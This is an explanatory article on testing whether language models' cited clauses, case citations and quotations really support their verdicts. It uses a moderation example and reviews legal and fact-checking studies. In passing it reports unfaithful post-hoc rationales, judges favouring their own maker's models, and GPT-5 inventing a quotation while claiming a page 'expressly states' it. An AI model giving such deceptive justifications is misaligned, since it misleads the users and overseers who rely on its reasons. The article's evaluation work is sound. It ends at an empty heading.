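# Checking Whether a Model's Cited Reasons Support Its Verdict

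## What it means for a cited reason to support a verdict

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now judge cases against written standards, such as whether a post breaks a platform's policy, whether conduct breaks a law, or whether the evidence supports a claim. The model returns a verdict, such as "violates" or "supported", and usually a rationale, which explains the verdict. The rationale cites grounds, which are the clauses, passages or principles the model gives as its reasons. Many grounds are provisions, the numbered units of a law, contract, policy or code. Checking a rationale is separate from checking whether the verdict is right. It means finding out whether the grounds are real, whether they bear on the case, and whether they had any part in producing the verdict.

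### One post and five faulty rationales

Suppose a platform's policy contains these clauses:

- Clause 4.1: do not publish a person's home address without that person's consent.
- Clause 6.1: do not post spam.
- Clause 7.3: do not urge others to confront a person at home.

A user posts a neighbour's address and urges followers to go there. The neighbour never agreed to this. The correct verdict is "violates", and clauses 4.1 and 7.3 are each enough for it. Now suppose that five models all return "violates", each with a different rationale:

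- One cites clause 4.9, on "exposing private individuals". The policy has no clause 4.9.
- One cites clause 6.1 and quotes it accurately. The post is not spam.
- One cites clause 4.1 for the statement that the platform forbids any mention of a private individual. Clause 4.1 covers home addresses and nothing else.
- One quotes clause 4.1 correctly and adds that the neighbour had consented. Those reasons lead to "allowed", yet the last line reads "violates".
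- One cites clause 4.1, quotes it correctly and applies it correctly. Delete clause 4.1 from the policy, run the model again, and it still returns "violates".

All five get full marks for accuracy, but the user who receives the decision might not rate them all so highly. Someone whose post was wrongly labelled spam has good grounds to appeal, even though the post should stay down. And a model that misreads clause 4.1 as a ban on mentioning private individuals will probably reach the wrong verdict when a user thanks a neighbour by name.

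### Six questions

Each faulty rationale fails a different test. The table defines the tests, along with what a checker needs in order to run them.

| Question | The answer is yes when | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A reader can find the cited provision or quotation in the source named. | The source |
| Support | The cited passage bears out the specific statement that cites it. | The passage and the statement |
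| Applicability | The facts meet the conditions of the cited provision, and no exception, date or limit of scope takes the case out of it. | The provision, its exceptions and the facts |
| Entailment | The verdict follows from the cited provisions together with the stated facts. | The rationale and the provisions |
| Rule dependence | The verdict would change if someone changed the rule in a way that matters to the case. | A way to rerun the model on an altered rule |
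| Faithfulness | The stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. | Evidence about how the model reached the verdict |

The first check is whether the cited passage exists, because a statement can't be compared with a missing passage. After that, a citation can pass one check and fail another. The spam clause exists and is quoted accurately, but it does not apply. The misread clause 4.1 exists and applies, but it does not support the statement that cites it. The entailment check assumes that the stated facts are true. The rationale with the consenting neighbour fails this check because clause 4.1 and the neighbour's consent do not together imply the verdict "violates". The rationale also makes a separate factual error, since the neighbour never consented.

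Some evaluations already score several of these questions separately. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents audit hospital records and cite the clinical policies behind their verdicts. A program checks whether each citation points to a real document and a valid range of lines. A language model then judges whether the cited passage supports the specific claim, since a passage on a related topic is not enough. A third measure compares the cited documents with an expert-written list of the documents that govern the case. Because this measure compares whole documents, an agent can score well on it by citing the right guideline even if it misses the exception that decides the case.

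Exceptions are a large part of why applicability is hard to judge. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke platform policies down into 93 small rules and 92 relations between them. In some pairs one rule overrides another, as when an exception for posts that condemn violence overrides a ban on certain violent content. In others one condition acts as a gate, so that the ban applies only if the user shares the content to celebrate or mock. Consent is the gate in clause 4.1. A moderator who sees only the post often cannot tell whether the neighbour agreed. Lu and colleagues would label such a case "underdetermined" and defer the verdict until someone supplies the missing fact.

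The deletion example needs more care than the other four because the post also breaks clause 7.3, so "violates" is still the right verdict after clause 4.1 is deleted. This is a case of overdetermination, meaning that two or more grounds are each enough for the verdict. An unchanged verdict could mean that the model correctly relied on clause 7.3, or that it would have returned "violates" under any policy. Deleting both clauses separates the two explanations. The post then breaks no rule, so a model that still returns "violates" is not applying the policy it received.

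Faithfulness is easy to confuse with rule dependence. Rule dependence is whether the verdict depends on the rule, so a tester can measure it even on a model that gives no reasons. Faithfulness is whether the rationale accurately describes what the verdict depends on. Suppose that deleting clause 7.3 flips the verdict and deleting clause 4.1 does nothing, but the rationale cites only clause 4.1. The verdict depends on the policy, but the rationale is unfaithful because it cites the wrong clause. If a verdict doesn't depend on the rules at all, a rationale that calls the post dangerous and cites no clause may still be faithful.

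Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader. An explanation can have either without the other. Post-hoc justification, usually called post-rationalization in the case of citations, is when a model gives reasons for a verdict it reached in another way. Such reasons tend to be plausible but aren't guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because whether the explanation is faithful has legal consequences.

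They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. A reader who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, so a reader's approval measures how plausible the explanation seems. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. The problem is still open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes every current test as a proxy with its own assumptions and notes that conclusions vary across tasks and models.

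### Why accuracy misses the defects

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference answer. When only two answers are possible, guessing at random gets about half of them right, and always giving the more common answer does better if the cases are unevenly split. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predict the outcome of 22 freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The court had found a violation in 77% of them, so answering "violation" every time would score 77%. GPT-5.4 also scored 77% under two of three prompts, and got one more case right under the third.

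The imbalance is far greater on social media. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 2.7% of them unsafe, so a program that passed every post would be 97.3% accurate. Balancing the cases removes this advantage, but always answering "no rules broken" still scores 50% in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), where a model must name the exact rule whenever a post breaks one.

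A model that relies on surface cues is harder to spot than one that always gives the same answer, because its verdicts vary from case to case and look considered. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) give the classic demonstration in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They trained four models to decide whether one sentence implies another. All four did well on the standard test, but they behaved as if a sentence implied any other sentence made from its words. For example, they treated "The actor was paid by the judge" as implying "The actor paid the judge". On examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would give 50%.

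A moderation model could do the same with the neighbour's post. A street number followed by "go there" is a decent cue for a violation, and a model that relied on it would get this case right without reading the policy. It would also wrongly flag a bakery's post inviting customers to its opening. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) test compliance systems by deleting the rule. They point out in *Verdict Without the Rule* that a correct verdict reached without the rule looks identical to one that needed it. In Chatrath and colleagues' hospital audits, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points once they stopped crediting correct verdicts that involved a prohibited shortcut.

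### Judges, guard models, retrieval and kappa

Reading thousands of rationales by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies text. The judge receives the rationale, the source and instructions, and returns a label such as "supported". But Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that weak judges often accept wrong answers when fluent reasoning comes with them, and that reasoning that looks high-quality misleads even strong judges. A judge that only reads a rationale can test support or entailment, but its faithfulness ratings seem to measure plausibility instead, a problem Jacovi and Goldberg warned about with human readers.

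A guard model checks the inputs or outputs of another system against a safety or compliance policy. Some guard models use a fixed list of harms, such as the 14 categories of Meta's Llama Guard 3. Others apply a policy the developer supplies, such as the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A guard with a fixed list has no obvious place for clause 4.1. When Sadhu and colleagues put regulations into a slot meant for one of Llama Guard's own categories, the model's accuracy was 51%, against 90–92% for general-purpose models on the same cases. They attribute this to a mismatch between model and task, so the result is little evidence about guard models built for custom policies.

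In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for relevant passages, and the model then answers from them, usually with citations. The length of policies makes this tempting. Majumdar and colleagues count 3,014 words in Bluesky's and 26,298 in Meta's. Retrieval gives the model real text, which makes it less likely to cite a clause that doesn't exist. But if the search for the neighbour's post returns clause 6.1 and misses clauses 4.1 and 7.3, the model has only an inapplicable clause to cite.

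Whether the graders are people or models, somebody has to check that they agree. Raw agreement overstates their consistency because some of it is due to chance. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could have. If two reviewers each label half of all posts "violates", they would agree half the time by chance. If they actually agree on 80% of posts, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

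The same 80% agreement can yield a different kappa. Two clinicians in Chatrath and colleagues' study agreed on 80% of verdicts, but because they had four verdicts to choose from, chance agreement was lower, about 35% if one works backwards from the result, and kappa was 0.69. Lopsided labels raise chance agreement and so lower kappa. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an LLM judge and the human authors agreed on 102 of 105 responses, yet kappa was 0. The judge had labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccuracies the human authors found, and chance alone predicts 102 agreements. A low kappa can reflect poor grading or just too few cases of one kind, and readers need the raw counts to tell which.

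LLM judges have a mixed record. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, a single LLM judgement on yes-or-no criteria matched a human reviewer about as well as two humans matched each other (kappa 0.74 against 0.75). Raina and colleagues used a vaguer criterion, asking three LLM judges to score how comprehensive each step of a legal argument was from 1 to 5. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average of three law students' scores (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect). It seems sensible to trust an LLM judge more on whether a passage states something than on whether reasoning is good, and in both cases to compare its judgements with people's on the task at hand.

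### Who needs the checks

Lawyers have to present their citations to a court, and industry surveys that Raina and colleagues mention suggest that 60–70% of legal professionals use generative AI at least weekly. In one test, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) changed the page number in a citation to a real US appeals court decision from 1464 to 1467. The model answered that the citation was on point. The citation named the right case, and the case did concern a jury verdict, but the principle it was cited for was not on that page.

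The European Union's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union text) requires an online platform that removes a post to send the user a statement of reasons. If the post broke the platform's own terms, the statement must refer to the contractual ground and explain why the content is incompatible with it. For the neighbour's post, neither the word "violates" nor a reference to clause 4.9 would be enough on its own. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded about 3.8 billion such statements over six months in 2026, and 43% of decisions were fully automated. That percentage covers every kind of automation, not only language models.

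Fact-checkers need a passage they can show to readers. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the model has marked at least one retrieved passage as supporting or refuting the claim, respectively, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise it replaces the verdict with "not enough information". This rule catches verdicts that conflict with the model's own reading of the evidence, but it cannot catch a misreading because the same model supplies both the verdict and the reading.

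Several AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and researchers use LLM judges to grade compliance. Two of the judges in *SpecEval* (2025), one from Google and one from OpenAI, gave slightly higher scores to their own maker's models when grading against that maker's rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models graded answers against OpenAI's published rules and agreed only moderately. Much of the disagreement came from interpreting the same principle differently. The paper treats those disagreements as a guide to which rules need clearer wording or more examples.

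## Whether the cited provision or quotation exists

The rationale that cited clause 4.9 is the easiest of the five to catch, because anyone with a copy of the platform's policy can see that it has no such clause. An ordinary program can do most of this check, since it doesn't require judging whether the post breaks the policy. The result's reliability depends mainly on the list of real provisions that the program searches. One published rate of invented citations was almost entirely due to gaps in that list.

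### Looking up a citation

Two studies show the procedure at work on statutes. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, tested language models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked models' answers to questions about Ukrainian law. The steps are:

1. Extract the citation. Ovcharov's program uses regular expressions, which are search patterns for text such as "Art. 625 of the Civil Code". It never checks a citation written in a form that no pattern matches.
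2. Normalise its form, so that "Art. 625 CC" and "Article 625, Civil Code" become the same pair of code and number. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also convert Thai numerals to Arabic ones, drop sub-paragraph markers, and tolerate small differences in the name of the law.
3. Look it up in a register, which is a list of the provisions that exist. The Thai register covers 106,041 sections of 5,912 laws.
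4. Find the version in force on the relevant date. For this the Thai register holds 394,943 dated texts, or nearly four per section.
5. If the rationale quotes the provision, search for the quoted words in that version.

Normalisation affects which errors the check can catch. If the program drops sub-paragraph markers, an invented paragraph of a real section will pass. If it matches names too loosely, it can match an invented law to a real one with a similar name, but if it matches them too strictly, it will flag a real law whose name the model abbreviated.

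The fourth step is easy to skip, but it affects many cases. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 51% cite law that Parliament or another authority has since amended or repealed, rising to 67% for the Supreme Court. In a 2014 case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused the claim because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A later amendment added them. A model that relies on today's text will cite the right section number but wrongly conclude that the sister gets the money.

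A check on section numbers alone misses this kind of error. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the right sections in either the old text or the current one, and graded the answers out of 10. The models scored 0.45 points lower with the current text when an amendment had changed the rule needed to answer the question, and no lower when it had changed only the wording. In the cases where the rule had changed, the score for citing the same sections as the court fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

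### Five kinds of citation error

A citation to a US court decision has more parts than a clause number, and any of them can be wrong. For example, "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" refers to a decision that starts on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports. The second page number, 767, is the pincite, the page that supports the lawyer's point. The brackets give the court and the year.

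In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors they found in real court filings into five types. They then planted such errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, added some statements that language models had written about cases, and measured how many errors AI systems could find. The table gives the results for two systems that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. One ran GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the other was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8.

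| Error | What is wrong | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists. | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the volume and page belong to two different cases. | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pincite | The case is right, but the page does not support the point. | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words are not in the decision. | 95.2% | 71.7% |
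| Content misrepresentation | The case is real but does not say what the brief claims. | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Content misrepresentation is a failure of support, so checking a register cannot detect it. The pincite result arose because page numbers were often unavailable. For many cases, only the subscription services Westlaw and LexisNexis show them. About a fifth of the opinions that the systems in the study retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so pincites could not be checked against them. The model that accepted page 1467 in place of 1464 in *Is this Citation on Point?* missed a pincite error.

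Both tools also flag passages that are correct. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, up from 58% without them, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were errors. Claude Code found 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 therefore suits a law clerk who has time to check every flag; otherwise Claude Code is the better choice. On ordinary briefs, a larger share of both tools' flags would probably be false alarms, because errors are likely rarer there than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contain one.

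The GPT-5 system also found more than ten mistakes by human lawyers in the original briefs, such as "587 U.S. 460" for "567 U.S. 460". A citation that fails the lookup is wrong, but a language model didn't necessarily write it.

### How often models invent provisions

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a lawyer filed a brief containing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, made the problem famous. Liu and colleagues have since identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number is still growing. Judges now routinely punish lawyers for such filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken rules of professional conduct over a brief containing authorities that AI had made up. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them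 and spared the third, who had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.

Newer models have not always cited cases more accurately. Liu and colleagues gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks and counted citations that matched no case or carried the wrong case name. The rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.2% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, and rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases and less famous ones per document than GPT-3.5 did, so there are more citations to check and each check takes longer.

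Models seem to cite laws more accurately than precedents. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models. The graduate marked 15% of the mentions of laws and 67% of the mentions of precedents as false.

The most recent figures come from Akarajaradwong and colleagues, who had 33 models answer 500 Thai cases from memory. The models invented 19,815 citations, of which 16,209 named a law that does not exist and 3,606 named a nonexistent section of a real law. Weaker models produced most of these, and two small NVIDIA models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, account for most of the invented laws. The best models rarely invented citations. Claude Fable 5.1 made up none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude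 Fable 5.2 made up one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon made up one of 3,692.

A tool for searching the statute book removed most of the remaining inventions, provided that the model used it:

| Model | Invented, from memory | Invented, with search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% | 6.7% |
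| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% | 23.8% |

OpenThaiGPT never called the search tool, so its rate of citing nonexistent sections did not change. All 13 proprietary models were at or near zero, because a model that searches can copy a section's identifier from the text it retrieves, and a copied identifier belongs to a real section. That section may still be the wrong one. With search, only 39% of the sections Claude Fable 5.1 cited were ones the court had relied on, although many of the others may also have been relevant.

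### Gaps in the register

A lookup flags every citation that is missing from the register, but the flag is the same whether the model invented the citation or the register is incomplete.

An earlier version of Ovcharov's study counted a provision as real if it appeared in a register of every provision cited in a collection of Ukrainian court decisions. Using the first register, which drew on roughly 33,000 decisions, Ovcharov reported that models had hallucinated, or invented, 13–21% of their citations. Ten weeks later, a routine update had expanded the register to 58 million decisions. When Ovcharov checked the same answers against it, the average share of missing citations for four commercial models fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%.

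The 13% had come from a fifth system, which retrieved passages from the same court decisions that supplied the register. Ovcharov dropped this system from the comparison because any overlap between its sources and the register would raise its score. The first register had flagged 54 different citations in the system's answers, but a separate database of legislation showed that all 54 were real. For example, the system had cited articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, the chapter on liability for customs violations, when asked about that subject, but the first register contained none of them. Ovcharov withdrew the 13–21% figure.

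Gaps of this kind are more likely for provisions that courts rarely cite. If a register contains a random share p of all citations ever made, a provision that courts have cited k times appears in it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p = 0.001, for example, a provision cited 5,000 times has a 99% chance of appearing, while one cited ten times has a 1% chance. Ovcharov used this formula to simulate the small register and came within 0.018 of its actual scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, without using any information about the models. The low scores therefore reflected how often the models cited rarely litigated law. Ovcharov also resampled the 100 test questions and could not reliably distinguish any two of the four models with either register.

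Invented numbers show how a modest gap can swamp the result. Suppose that models make up 1% of their citations, that the register covers 85% of the real provisions they cite, and that the lookup flags everything missing. The share of citations flagged is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.1585, or 15.9%.

Only about 6% of those flags (0.01 / 0.1585) are inventions. With 99% coverage, 2.0% of citations are flagged, and half of those are inventions. If models improve and invent only 0.1% of citations, 9% of the flags are inventions even at 99% coverage, so a register that was good enough for the models of 2023 may be useless for ranking the best current ones.

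A careful checker looks further when a citation is missing from a database. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 real citations that CourtListener's lookup does not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged 11%. In one case, GPT-5 searched the web and found a filing in another court that cited the same unpublished decision. When the lookup failed, Claude Code often searched for the decision itself, which can confirm that the case exists but does not check the citation number.

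Another option is to allow a third answer, "cannot decide". Akarajaradwong and colleagues exclude from their count any citation to a ministerial regulation, to an amending act, or to a section of a repealed law whose text they don't have. This avoids counting a real law as invented because it is missing from the register, but it also excludes invented ministerial regulations, so the true rates of invention could be somewhat higher than the published ones.

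Even a very large register cannot always show whether a provision was invented, because a search for a repealed or unindexed provision also returns nothing. Only four of the different provisions the models cited were missing from Ovcharov's second register. Two were clearly invented: article 393 of a code that ends at 193, and article 1522 of a code that ends at 1308. The third was a real article that no court in the collection had cited. The fourth, article 261 of the Labour Code, falls within the code's range but appears in no edition in the legislation database. Ovcharov suspects that it was repealed but could not confirm this.

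Researchers who need only an overall rate of invented references can estimate how often real references fail to match and subtract that. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some references matched nothing even before ChatGPT existed, because of parsing errors and unindexed sources, so they counted only the excess over that earlier rate. They estimate that 146,932 invented references appeared in papers in four large repositories in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The method doesn't identify which individual references are invented, so an editor can't use it to decide which ones to remove.

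This matters much less when a platform checks decisions against its own policy, because the register is a single document that the company wrote, and it is complete as long as the company keeps the old versions. If a model cites clause 4.9 and no version contains it, the citation is fabricated.

### Matching quoted words

A checker searching for a quotation already has the source, unlike one looking up a citation, but deciding what counts as a match is difficult.

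In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) measured how much this decision matters. They asked language models for help with tasks that would breach Russian codes of professional ethics, such as those for notaries and auditors. An LLM judge then decided whether each answer conflicted with a particular clause. When the judge found that an answer violated a prohibition, it had to quote the part that showed the violation, so they searched for the quotation in the answer rather than in the code of ethics. Across 1,343 such verdicts, a search for the exact characters found 62% of the quotations, while one that ignored formatting and accepted partial matches found 94%.

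The strict search failed on 506 quotations. In 288 of them, the judge had left out formatting symbols, such as the asterisks that mark bold text. It had shortened or reordered another 133. Only 85 did not occur in the answer. Counting all 506 as fabricated evidence would have overstated the fabrication rate about sixfold. Anichkov and colleagues had set a pass mark of 95% in advance, and the judge narrowly missed it even with tolerant matching.

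A matcher that accepts partial matches could miss the misquotes that Liu and colleagues planted by swapping one or two words for synonyms, such as changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". It could also miss a change that reverses a rule. Clause 4.1 reads "do not publish a person's home address without that person's consent". A quotation that omits "not" still matches ten of the eleven words, or 91%.

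A sensible compromise is to remove formatting, standardise spacing and quotation marks, and then require the same words in the same order. Legal texts also need an allowance for the square brackets lawyers use to mark small changes, as in "[T]he parties' dispute". On Anichkov and colleagues' data, ignoring formatting alone would raise the share of matches from 62% to about 84%, leaving 218 quotations for a person to read, including all 85 that are really missing.

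An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out part of the provision. For example, "do not publish a person's home address" matches the wording of clause 4.1 but omits the part about consent.

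## Whether the cited passage says what is claimed and applies to the case

A cited clause can be real and still not say what the model claims, as with the misreading of clause 4.1, or not apply to the case, as when the spam clause is cited against a post that is not spam.

A cited passage that shares a topic with the case does not necessarily say what the model claims or apply to the case. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) describes a test in which the legal research tool Lexis+ AI had to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials. The tool relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated legal term.

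Error counts often combine misreported sources with inapplicable ones. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of errors by legal AI agents, has a single category for real sources that are either inapplicable or inaccurately described. The distinction still matters for repairing the rationale, because a misreported clause may only need to be restated correctly, while an inapplicable one must be removed.

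### How common the errors are

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions without internet access or search tools. For 350 of the questions, an LLM judge classified all 5,140 citations of numbered provisions in the answers. It rated 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as citing a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as citing a provision that does not exist. Looking up every citation in a complete register of provisions would therefore have caught only about 3% of the bad ones.

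The models ranged from 90.3% correct for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, which could have biased the results in its favor. A legal team checked a sample of the answers norm by norm and agreed with the judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a bad citation. When grading overall quality, the judge was harsher on GPT-5.4's answers than on the other models'. The models answered from memory and would probably do better if they could read the statutes.

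In the same study, how directly an answer addressed the question was weak evidence of how correct it was. Across 11,055 free-text answers, the correlation between the two was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship.

### Scoring support

Most support checks follow the same steps:

1. Split the rationale into statements, usually one per sentence.
2. Pair each statement with the passages it cites.
3. Ask a person or a model whether those passages bear out the whole statement.
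4. Add up the results.

For the third step, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, suggest putting "according to the citation" before the statement and asking whether the result is accurate. This works well on the misread clause, because "According to clause 4.1, the platform forbids any mention of a private individual" is plainly false.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, an early benchmark for this with two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements whose cited passages together fully support them. A statement without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a fully supported statement. A citation is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the remaining citations support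 the statement without it.

Here is the count for a rationale with four statements about the neighbour's post:

| Statement | Cites | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a home address requires the person's consent. | 4.1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Users may not urge others to confront someone at home. | 7.3 and 6.1 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Users may not mention private individuals. | 4.1 and 7.3 | No | 0 of 2 |
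| Repeat offenders lose their accounts. | None | No | None |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Two of the five citations count, so precision is 40%. The citation to clause 6.1, the spam clause, doesn't count because clause 7.3 supports the second statement without it.

When Gao and colleagues introduced the benchmark, even the best models' answers lacked full support from the cited passages about half the time on one set of everyday questions. Those models are long obsolete, but the two scores are still useful.

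One weakness is that the scores ignore partial support. Suppose a statement covers both the address rule and the confrontation rule, and cites clause 4.1 along with a help page that sets out both. Clause 4.1 supports half of the statement, but it counts as irrelevant because the help page supports the whole statement by itself. Thakur and colleagues give half credit for partial support. In their example, one sentence has a partly supporting citation, a second has a fully supporting one, and a third has none. Precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 and recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5.

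A more serious weakness is that high scores are easy to get. When Gao and colleagues copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited it, the citation scores were almost perfect, although the answers were often incomplete. Similarly, a rationale that accurately restates the spam clause and cites it scores 100% on both measures, whether or not the clause applies to the case.

People and models also often disagree about whether a passage supports a sentence. Thakur and colleagues compared the labels that human assessors and GPT-4o gave to 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, choosing from "full", "partial" and "no support". The two agreed on 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o chose "no support" for 18% and the human assessors for 35%. On other topics, where the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement rose to 72%, though some of that rise may be due to people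 deferring to the label. The human labels weren't clearly better, since another person who re-examined 537 of the pairs agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors.

GPT-4o's tendency to avoid answering "no support" fits a pattern in later models. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. The decisions supported some claims, contradicted others and did not address the rest. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 97% right. Across all seven models, 4.3% of the contradicted claims were accepted as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address. A model can identify a contradiction from a single sentence, but it has to read the whole decision to establish that a claim is not addressed.

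Some of these mistakes happen because the models rely on their own knowledge of the law. One claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The decision gave only the number of the statute, which does cover that offence, so most models answered "supported". Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words are not in the decision. A practising lawyer might well accept the claim, so this standard is stricter than some users need, but it is the right one for catching a model that fills gaps in a policy with what policies usually contain.

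### The right case but the wrong page

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, the source of the earlier example about page 1467, Apurv Verma corrupted real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs in three ways. Some pointed to a case from an unrelated document. Others pointed to a different case cited in the same opinion, which kept the subject similar. The hardest kind kept the case and changed only the page number.

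Each model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gave no page. It produced a verdict on whether the citation supported the paragraph's claim, with an explanation. Because Verma's models were given the text, their misses were reading errors, whereas the agents that Liu and colleagues tested often had no access to the pages.

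The table gives the range across fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

| | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong case, caught | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Related case, caught | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Wrong page, caught | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| Valid citations wrongly rejected | 4–44% | 5–52% |

A model that catches many errors can still be less useful if it also rejects many valid citations. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, 61%, but also rejected 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of valid citations but caught the fewest wrong pages, 37%. Extended reasoning raised the share of wrong pages GPT-5.4 caught from 49% to 60% and lowered the share of valid citations it rejected from 16% to 13%. Newer models have since replaced the best of the fourteen and may do better.

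In about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, its rationale included a false claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something. One citation was for the principle that a company's statements must be read in context, but the substituted page described competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence about context that does not appear on the page, so a lawyer who read only the rationale would have no reason to doubt it.

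A text search would have caught many of these errors. When the paragraph quoted the cited case and GPT-5 accepted the wrong page, the quotation was missing from that page 92% of the time. In the other 8%, the page did contain the quoted words, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept it. Three legal analysts checked samples of the test and agreed with the intended answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The true catch rates may therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows.

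Verma then tried a stricter prompt, which the study calls page-grounded. It told the model to:

- check that any quoted words appear in the text supplied;
- judge that page and not the case as a whole;
- separate a shared topic from support for the specific claim;
- avoid writing "expressly states" unless it could locate the words or a close paraphrase.

The prompt also included an example of a citation to the right case but the wrong page. With this prompt, the share of wrong pages the models caught rose by 10 to 28 percentage points in court opinions and by 7 to 36 points in briefs. The false alarm rate also rose, by 1 to 25 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on court opinions, it rose more than the share of wrong pages caught.

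Whether the stricter prompt is worth using depends on the model and on how rare errors are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations in court opinions give the wrong page. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would catch about 37 of them instead of 30, but it would wrongly reject about 185 valid citations instead of 124. That is around nine extra false alarms for each extra error caught. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 26 errors instead of 18 and wrongly reject 48 valid citations instead of 39, which is just over one extra false alarm for each extra error caught.

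### What makes a clause apply

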